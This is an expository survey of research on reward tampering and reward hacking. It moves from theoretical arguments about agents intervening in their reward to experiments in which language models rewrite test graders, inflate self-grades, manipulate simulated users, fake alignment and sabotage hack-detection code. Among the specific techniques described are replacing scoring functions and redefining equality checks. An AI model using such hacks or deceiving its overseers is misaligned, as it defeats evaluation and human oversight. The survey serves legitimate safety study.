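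Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise a reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that reward itself. If the instruction is instead to maximise what someone *would have written* if nobody had turned the agent on, the agent learns nothing about the right answer by writing its own message.

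But the designer must specify much more in advance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. An agent that people can correct can therefore influence the corrections, much as it can influence a critic's inputs.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" to describe a setting where, whatever policy the AI system follows, people's preferences develop as they would if it did nothing. Armstrong's definition is instead about what the agent learns, so a counterfactual agent could meet it and still change a real user's preferences.

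### Why an advanced agent might intervene in its reward

Direct learning requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't determine this relationship from its observations alone.

An agent that has always received a reward when its camera showed a diamond in the goal area might conclude that the reward is for the diamond, or for the signal the diamond causes. Both explanations make the same predictions as long as the camera works properly. If the agent tapes a fake diamond to the lens, its reward rises, which fits the signal explanation and contradicts the diamond explanation. No observation could refute the signal explanation, because the agent learns about its reward only through the signal.

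An agent may think it worth testing this even if it considers the signal explanation unlikely. Suppose that it has 1,000 steps left and can earn 1 a step honestly. Fitting four fake diamonds takes ten unpaid steps. If the reward is for the signal, the agent then earns 4 a step and gains

$$990 \times 4 - 1{,}000 = 2{,}960$$

compared with honest work. If the reward is for the diamond, it loses ten steps' pay and goes back to work. With $p$ as the probability of the signal explanation, the test is worthwhile when

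$$2{,}960\,p > 10\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 0.0034$$

or about one chance in 300. With a million steps left, about one chance in 300,000 is enough.

According to a popular account in Startup Daily, such an agent might be dangerous because it would compete with people for energy. An agent whose goal is to keep its camera showing a 1 forever can always use more energy to protect the camera from accidents and from people. Another version of the account, in The Decoder, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

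The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the signal explanation, does not start out almost certain that it is false, plans far enough ahead for a test to be worthwhile, and can interfere with the signal. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this last assumption can fail for a system with very restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible. The conclusion about human survival also requires the agent to be able to beat people who try to stop it. An agent that can't do that could still satisfy the earlier assumptions and tamper with its reward.

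### Objections and ways out

Trained systems may not aim for reward at all, an objection that also applies to the earlier proofs about idealised agents. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that explicitly predicts its reward and plans to maximise it. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the paper's first author, lists this objection among its topics.

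A designer might also give the agent a strong initial bias towards explanations about the world. In the example, a bias of 1,000 to 1 would prevent the test with 1,000 steps left, but not with a million. A rule that excluded the signal explanation would work at any horizon, but the designer would have to state what the reward is supposed to refer to.

Other proposals limit how the agent plans. Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about short-sighted planning, imitating people, quantilising, risk aversion and inferring goals from behaviour. An earlier paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes an agent that relies on a human mentor at first and less over time. Given one further assumption, the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world can affect its reward, so it has no incentive to gain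 power there.

*MONA* (2025) uses the same path criterion as the work on reward tampering in a proof about short-sighted planning. A MONA agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer who considers the longer-term effects. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, but a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the state and reward at the present step. It therefore has no reason to begin a ten-step plan to cover its camera, though it might still tamper if a single action were enough.

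### Formal results since 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that rewiring the reward is the best action whenever it is possible. The proof assumes that rewiring guarantees a fixed reward at every later step, and that this reward is higher than any the agent could get legitimately. The result is unsurprising under those assumptions, and as with the delusion box, it may not hold if rewiring might fail or takes several steps that give no reward.

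*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if people would shut such an agent down for tampering, its best plan is to seem cooperative and wait to tamper until it can stop them. If so, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that the agent had no incentive to tamper.

An agent could also tamper when tampering isn't the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents with a capped reward, like hunger that food can satisfy. The agents can also get this reward by tampering, but abandoning the task to do so is not optimal. A proof about optimal behaviour therefore can't guarantee that a learning agent will keep doing the task, because the agent may not learn the optimal policy.

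Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a practical learning method. When the agent receives a reward that differs from what it predicted, it does the following:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It estimates how well each copy would then perform, using its present model of reward and its present value estimates.
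3. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

The test used a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The agent first trains in a world without the switch. If it later receives 10 for a rock, a copy of the agent trained on that experience begins to favour rocks. The agent's current model still assigns rocks −1, so the copy scores worse and the agent discards the experience.

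The method did about as well as training on the true reward in this world, three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. Opryshko and colleagues also proved that if the agent's estimates are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can't make the resulting policy more than $2\epsilon$ worse than the one trained without it. This guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could still add up.

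The method needs some initial experience free of tampering, and it did no better than ordinary learning when it had none. In the tomato-watering world, the test that involved input tampering, it also needed a model of the plants that the bucket couldn't affect. The researchers had to supply this model because a deceived agent lacks the accurate information it contains.

A simpler method, which froze the initial reward model, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed badly where the frozen model contained errors. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that their own method won't remove a loophole that the initial model already rewards, such as the repeated targets in CoastRunners.

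## 2022 to 2026: people and models in the role of critic

The method of Opryshko and colleagues starts from a roughly correct model of reward, which is a modest requirement in a gridworld. But nobody can write a function that correctly scores every possible summary, apology or piece of medical advice, so developers of language models use people, other models, or the model they are training as judges. Some of these judges change over time, and some are part of the system they judge.

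### Three kinds of judge

From about 2022, developers widely used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe it, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for a prompt $p$, training adjusts the reward model $R$ to reduce

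$$-\log \sigma\big(R(p, y^+) - R(p, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the difference is still 1.

A reward model is a critic in the textbook sense, even though it is learned, because it scores answers instead of predicting later reward. Its standard approximates the raters' preferences.

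| Judge | Is it fixed? | Is it outside the model? | How the model can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No, people learn and change their minds | Yes | By what it tells the person |
| A reward model trained on ratings | Only until developers retrain it | Yes | Through the raters, and through its own answers if they become training data |
| The model itself | No, each update can change how it judges | No | Directly, because it produces both the answer and the score |

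A language model can't influence a frozen reward model, but training can push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, levels of difficulty or formats.

This seems to have happened to the model for Indian languages described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). Its developers trained a judge and then trained the language model against it. On tasks that called for an answer in English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent, and the model often copied the Indian-language source text instead. The judge wasn't given the model's hidden reasoning, and the length of that reasoning drifted. Giving 30 per cent of the training to tasks with checkable answers didn't help, because too many were tasks that the model almost always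 solved or almost always failed. The judge was outside the model, but the developers had compared its verdicts with model-generated labels rather than the preferences of Indian users.

### Whose preferences should count

A person differs from a frozen reward model in that the system can change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, extends the Markov decision process to cover this. Each possible state of a person's mind, $\theta$, has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the system's actions can change it along with the rest of the world:

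$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, \theta_t,\, a_t)$$

The same event can then have several scores, and the designer has to choose whose score counts.

In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores being shown them at −100. But once he has seen them he becomes a believer, and scores the same action at +100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his original views. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0, and compare two policies over three steps:

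| Whose preferences count | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | 3 × (−100) = −300 | 0 |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks roughly follow the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under that row, turning Bob into a believer lowers the reward at first but brings a net gain from the third step. RLHF is closer to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Under the second row, influencing Bob brings a net gain immediately.

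Using Bob's initial preferences works better here only because he started out without the belief. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back to the belief if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Using initial preferences can also lead a system to change the person it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score every step at −10.

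Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which rules out helping the person to improve on them. Another covers only one step ahead, but a system can still gain from clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, in every state of mind they could reach. Bob's judgments in his two states of mind conflict so completely that only doing nothing passes this test.

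The model doesn't determine which kinds of influence are acceptable. If the conspiracy theories were exercise classes that Bob dreads at first and later loves, the same numbers would apply to a change that many people would welcome. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the designer knows exactly what people want and how their preferences change, so the choice would be harder in practice.

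### Training on users who can be influenced

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit its judges. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and gave it about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Other language models played the users in conversations of one or two turns and rated the replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had the new version talk to users, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

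| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
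| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The original model gave some harmful advice and showed a good deal of political agreement, but otherwise had almost no problems. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Models from the Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

These are different kinds of reward hacking. In the therapy setting, users already wanted encouragement, so the model mainly exploited a poor standard, which is reward gaming. The false booking confirmations are closer to input tampering, because users couldn't see the tool and judged the reply on false information. The advice setting is the clearest case of feedback tampering, because the model changed what users did and how they felt afterwards, and their later ratings trained the next version.

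Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, using background descriptions which implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly. This earns the highest reward because it pleases both groups.

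It is also hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed none when 2 per cent of users were exploitable. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

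The experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. For supporting evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead people evaluating factual answers and code. Paid raters should be somewhat harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can only use tactics that work on raters in general.

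### A model that scores its own answers

People are slow and expensive judges, and a frozen reward model can't get any better. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to avoid both limits by having one model write answers and judge them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers, keeping only judgements that agreed with human rankings. The model then produced its own training data:

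1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored every answer out of 5 against written criteria, three times, and took the average.
4. The researchers paired its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and trained it to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

The resulting model repeated these steps to train its successor. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether the three models' answers were better than GPT-4 Turbo's. They also tested the three models' own judgements against human rankings.

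| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | Average answer length, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on the human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The judge's agreement with human rankings is the best evidence that it improved, because those rankings came from outside the training loop and the model received no new human examples of judging. The win rates are harder to interpret, because judges tend to rate longer answers more highly and the answers more than doubled in length. In a smaller blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also found improvement. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. Yuan and colleagues stopped after the third model and expected the improvement to level off eventually.

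The loop becomes easier to analyse without the written criteria. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward is just the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

If a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, their rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, so training favours the first answer whether or not it is correct. This can still be useful because a model's more probable answers are often right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites experiments on reasoning tasks where such rewards did better than trained reward models.

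### Votes and confidence

In mathematics, researchers can measure how such a loop affects accuracy by withholding the correct answers during training and using them afterwards to check the model's. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each problem 32 times and treated its most common final answer as correct. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it didn't.

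Rewarding agreement with a model's most common answer can raise its accuracy. Suppose that, across 100 problems, a single attempt is right half the time but the most common answer is right for 70. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but it stops giving the correct answer to the other 30 problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a formal result showing that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even when that answer is wrong. In practice, learning from one problem also changes the answers to others, so accuracy can end up above or below 70 per cent.

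Shafayat and colleagues found large gains at first. The model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on roughly doubled at its peak, whichever of three training sets they used. With two of the training sets, it about matched a model trained on the correct answers. With DAPO, a difficult set and the largest at 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 per cent of that model's final performance.

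After roughly 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, the model collapsed. Its accuracy on the test problems began to fall, while agreement among its answers suddenly rose. Eventually, it wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem. If all 32 attempts end in "5", they agree and all earn the full reward. Samuel had kept one term of his checkers score fixed to prevent a similar failure. With one of the other training sets, the model also collapsed after more than two passes through the problems.

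Three changes helped, and each gave the model less control over its standard or less reason to abandon the task:

- The researchers could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a few problems with known answers. A sample of 1 per cent of DAPO was enough.
- They could collect the majority answers from the original model before training and keep them fixed. Training was then much more stable, with similar accuracy.
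- They could train on only the easiest third of the problems. The model then kept improving over three passes, and approached the accuracy of one trained on all the problems with correct answers.

The second change restores a fixed standard, but that standard is wrong wherever the original majority was wrong. The third works even if researchers don't know the answers and pick the easy problems by how often the model agrees with itself.

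Later experiments suggest that the collapse is common but not universal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model but one failed under prolonged training on votes or confidence. The exception, a small model specialised in mathematics, remained stable on mathematical problems when the reward came from voting, but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. Specialisation doesn't fully protect a model, because Shafayat's model was also specialised in mathematics and still collapsed.

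The damage depends on the training signal. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), training on confidence concentrates the model's probabilities on very few words or symbols, and this collapse affects its performance on other tasks. With voting, the model mostly learns to insert the same wrong final answer, and its performance on other tasks hardly changes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about when training without known answers works. Some of the gains may not come from the votes, since models have also improved after training on spurious rewards and may have seen the test problems before.

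### When the grade is the reward

A model that votes still has to produce matching answers to earn its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, removes this requirement. In their experiment, the model answers a question and then states a grade between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. Sutton and Barto's boundary rules out this arrangement.

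Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the first, the model gave no grade and was rewarded with an outside score. In the second, the model graded its answer, but the reward was still the outside score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 500 rounds on single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

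For summaries, the model Llama-3.1-8B behaved as follows:

| Source of the reward | Average reward | Outside score of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Outside score | About 0.20 | About 0.20 |
| The model's own grade | About 0.95 | About 0.05 |

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when grades determined the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. The models therefore overgraded their own summaries even when grades didn't affect the reward, and letting grades determine the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when grades were the reward and close to zero or negative when they weren't.

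The figure of 0.55 may exaggerate the models' overconfidence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so a model that grades it highly isn't necessarily wrong. This problem doesn't explain the difference between the two graded conditions, which used the same prompt and outside score.

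Mistral-7B still got about 75 per cent of arithmetic problems right when it controlled its reward, so inflating grades didn't always mean abandoning the task. Africa and Ting recommend keeping a model's self-assessment separate from its reward, but they warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it realised that people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

### Standards that can be revised

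Freezing the judge is only a partial answer to these failures. The judge for Indian languages was frozen during training and still gave bad guidance. People's aims also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. The assistant would deny her the right to change her mind if it always followed her first request, but that request would have no force if it followed every new one.

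A judge may also need to improve as the learner does. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises written grading criteria during training. Another language model examines the answers and recommends a "patch" if the learner is exploiting the criteria, for instance by stuffing answers with keywords, or an "upgrade" if the criteria have become too easy. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a judge alongside the agent it criticises. The agent improved more when it revised its work using the judge's criticism than when it tried again without it, and the relative advantage was greater late in training. This comparison supports the value of criticism but doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge.

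A judge's own work also has to be evaluated. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge earns reward if its criticism identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it and the text improves, but another judge determines whether this has happened. In the 1978 model by Buchanan and colleagues, such a chain of judges ended with the human designer. In one experiment in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen judge supplied the whole reward for a model that proposes machine-learning ideas, with no real test to check its verdicts. The judge voted several times on whether an idea would improve results, and the majority verdict set the reward. Taking more votes improved performance on two of the tasks, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

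The most detailed results come from work on mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge model and a proof-writing model in turn, using each to improve the other. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if fatally flawed, and the judge learned to match these scores. It could have matched them while reporting errors that did not exist, so mathematicians also scored its explanations, and a second judge learned from those scores to check whether the reported errors were real.

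The writer had the opposite weakness. When the researchers asked it to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a self-assessment as well as a proof, and rewarded both. If $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

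$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

With a well-reasoned self-assessment, so that $m$ is 1, the possible rewards include:

| Judge's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer therefore loses reward if it overrates a flawed proof, whereas the models in Africa and Ting's experiment gained reward by inflating their grades. The writer still gets more reward for a better proof than for an honest assessment of a bad one.

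As the writer improved, the judge had to recognise subtler errors. The researchers had the judge examine each new proof many times, used further checks to confirm the errors it reported, and trained it on the results. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts assessed these proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence than the high marks the model received from its own judge on another set of problems. The results show that the whole procedure worked, but not how much of the improvement came from updating the judge.

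DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind this model, has also moved towards self-judgement in its general-purpose systems. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the earlier DeepSeek-V3 gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by voting. Taking six votes raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, from 87.0 to 89.6.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the same network writes answers to hard-to-check tasks and judges them against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. The developers say that this produces "highly robust scoring" with only a small set of human annotations. The annotations and criteria provide a standard outside the model, but a weaker one than a mathematician's verdict on a proof, because experts can usually agree on whether a step in a proof follows, while reasonable people may want different things from the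 same essay.

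## 2024 to 2026: language models that can reach the code that grades them

Developers can use software tests as the critic for programming tasks. Tests take little compute to run, give the same result every time, and are unaffected by flattery. But a coding model works by writing files and running commands, and the tests are also files, often on the same computer. A model that can read or change them has more direct access to its critic than a model that writes essays for a human rater.

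A coding model can tamper with its reward by rewriting a test to accept anything. It can also game the reward by writing a program that stores the right answers to the few cases the tests check. Researchers often report a single rate of reward hacking that covers both.

### From flattery to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of gaming would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained it on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws. It first got more reward for agreeing with a user's politics, then for overpraising a user's work, and then for altering a file that held the checklist or criteria for its own work. In a final task, which they never trained it on, the model had access to what looked like the code that calculated its reward, while the user asked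 it to change something else.

The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those 45, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A comparison model trained to be helpful, but not put through the series, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At a rate of one in 730, it would have tampered about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

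Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, which made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series of tasks didn't prevent tampering either.

The model changed the grader in 45 trials and left it alone in more than 99.8 per cent of them overall, even though the researchers had made tampering easy by showing it the reward code. The experiment is good evidence that tampering can develop from milder faults, but a poor guide to how often it happens in practice.

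### What a model learns along with a hack

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, made the training more realistic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on coding environments from the company's own training runs that they knew to have weaknesses. The hacks were ending the test run early while signalling success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and changing how the test software reports failures. All three are forms of tampering because they interfere with the grading, even if the model leaves the tests unchanged.

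The model learned the hacks and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. The researchers measured this by asking it about its goals and giving it opportunities to do harm. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

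Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent. Preventing the hacks worked, as did safety training on a wider range of situations and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation, the model still learned to hack but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere.

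In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail, and hinted at two hacks. One was to end the run before the tests checked anything, which is tampering. The other was to write the expected outputs into the program, which is gaming. Models that learned to hack eventually did so in nearly every attempt.

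They measured wider misbehaviour in three ways. An automated auditor held varied conversations with the model, and a judge scored the transcripts on eight kinds of misconduct. In a scenario adapted from MacDiarmid and colleagues, the model could use blackmail material to block a new system for detecting misaligned reasoning. In another, it was a trading assistant that would gain influence if it framed a colleague for breaking the law. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten scores averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 for models that had learned to hack. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

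Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, even when someone argued against it. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated opinion of a hack therefore does not reliably predict how learning the hack will affect it. The evidence for inoculation prompts is also mixed, since another replication in 2026, by Golechha and others, found no measurable benefit.

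### Changing the test or changing the problem

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records which part of the grading a model interferes with. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle in which it has to combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, one answer is 2 × 3 + 7. The puzzle and the test are in separate files, and the model can rewrite both. It earns reward if the test passes. The researchers also check its answer against the original puzzle, but the model never receives that score.

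Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly on these puzzles with reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2 per cent that passed by cheating. When reinforcement learning followed this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96 per cent of its attempts, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked at all.

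The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the grader by replacing the check with one that always passed. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, changed the target in the puzzle file instead. In the puzzle above, it could change 13 to 12 and answer 2 + 3 + 7. This is input tampering, because the test then correctly checks a puzzle that the model has falsified. Locking the test file would have stopped the larger model's hack but not the smaller one's.

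Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models access to the function that tested their programs. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. From the start, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. After about ten training steps, they mostly switched to honest attempts. At about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message, and successful tampering soon dominated.

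The return to tampering depended on how much honest work paid. Suppose that a model's programs always compile and that it solves 5 per cent of the hard problems. Its honest attempts then earn an average of

$$0.5 + 0.05 \times 3 = 0.65$$

while a successful rewrite earns 3.5. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering.

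Their remedy uses the model's internal activity. They compared the activity produced by pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and the average difference gave them a "shortcut" direction. Each attempt then gets a score, $z$, for how far it lies in that direction compared with other attempts at the same problem, and one version of the method reduces its reward to

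$$r' = r - \alpha \max(z, 0)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the penalty reduces the reward for a tampering attempt with a $z$ of 1.5 from 3.5 to 0.5. Wu and Tang report that this penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than steering the model away from the shortcut direction during generation. The penalty also makes the model's own internal activity an input to its critic. They found that the shortcut direction barely changed during ordinary training or training with hacks, but training against the penalty adds a new pressure to change it.

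A model that can't edit its tests may still write incorrect code to pass a faulty one. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) falsely told models that a correct program had failed a test. Both open and proprietary models left the test unchanged but sometimes replaced the correct program with one that passed it, for instance by hard-coding the test's wrong answer.

### Hacks that pass between agents

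Developers increasingly have several agents work on one piece of software, so an agent may come across another's hacks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained agents that used the three kinds of tampering from the Anthropic study. They then showed some of these agents' programs to other models without that training. A program counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three methods, passed the weak test and failed a stricter test that blocked those methods.

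One source agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly changed how the test software reported failures. After reading 3 or 10 of its programs for other tasks, the new models hacked at these rates:

| Model | After 3 programs | After 10 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

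Most of the smaller open models stayed near zero. Models copied a second source agent, which mostly ended the test run early, much less often, and none did so more than 28 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues explain that a file that changes how tests report failures looks like part of an ordinary test setup, whereas a command to stop the run looks out of place. Some of the models may therefore have copied the file without recognising it as a hack.

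On hard tasks, hacks could persist along a chain of agents after their original source had left. In some chains that began with the early-ending hack, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it more and more often, and the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. Self-review and review by a separate agent both reduced the number of hacks in the finished work, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

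### What evaluators have seen in released models

In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately left the grader open or gave the model a reason to consider hacking. The evaluation organisation METR instead encountered the behaviour while measuring how well models do software and AI research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. In one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that seeing the entire scoring function made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

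Some of these hacks changed the grader, and others only exploited a leak. The same distinction applies to later reports:

| Model | What it did | Did it change the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success | Yes |
| o3 | Redefined equality so that the scorer would accept any answer | Yes |
| o3 | Found the answer the scorer had already calculated, and switched off a step needed to time the program | Yes, but only the timing |
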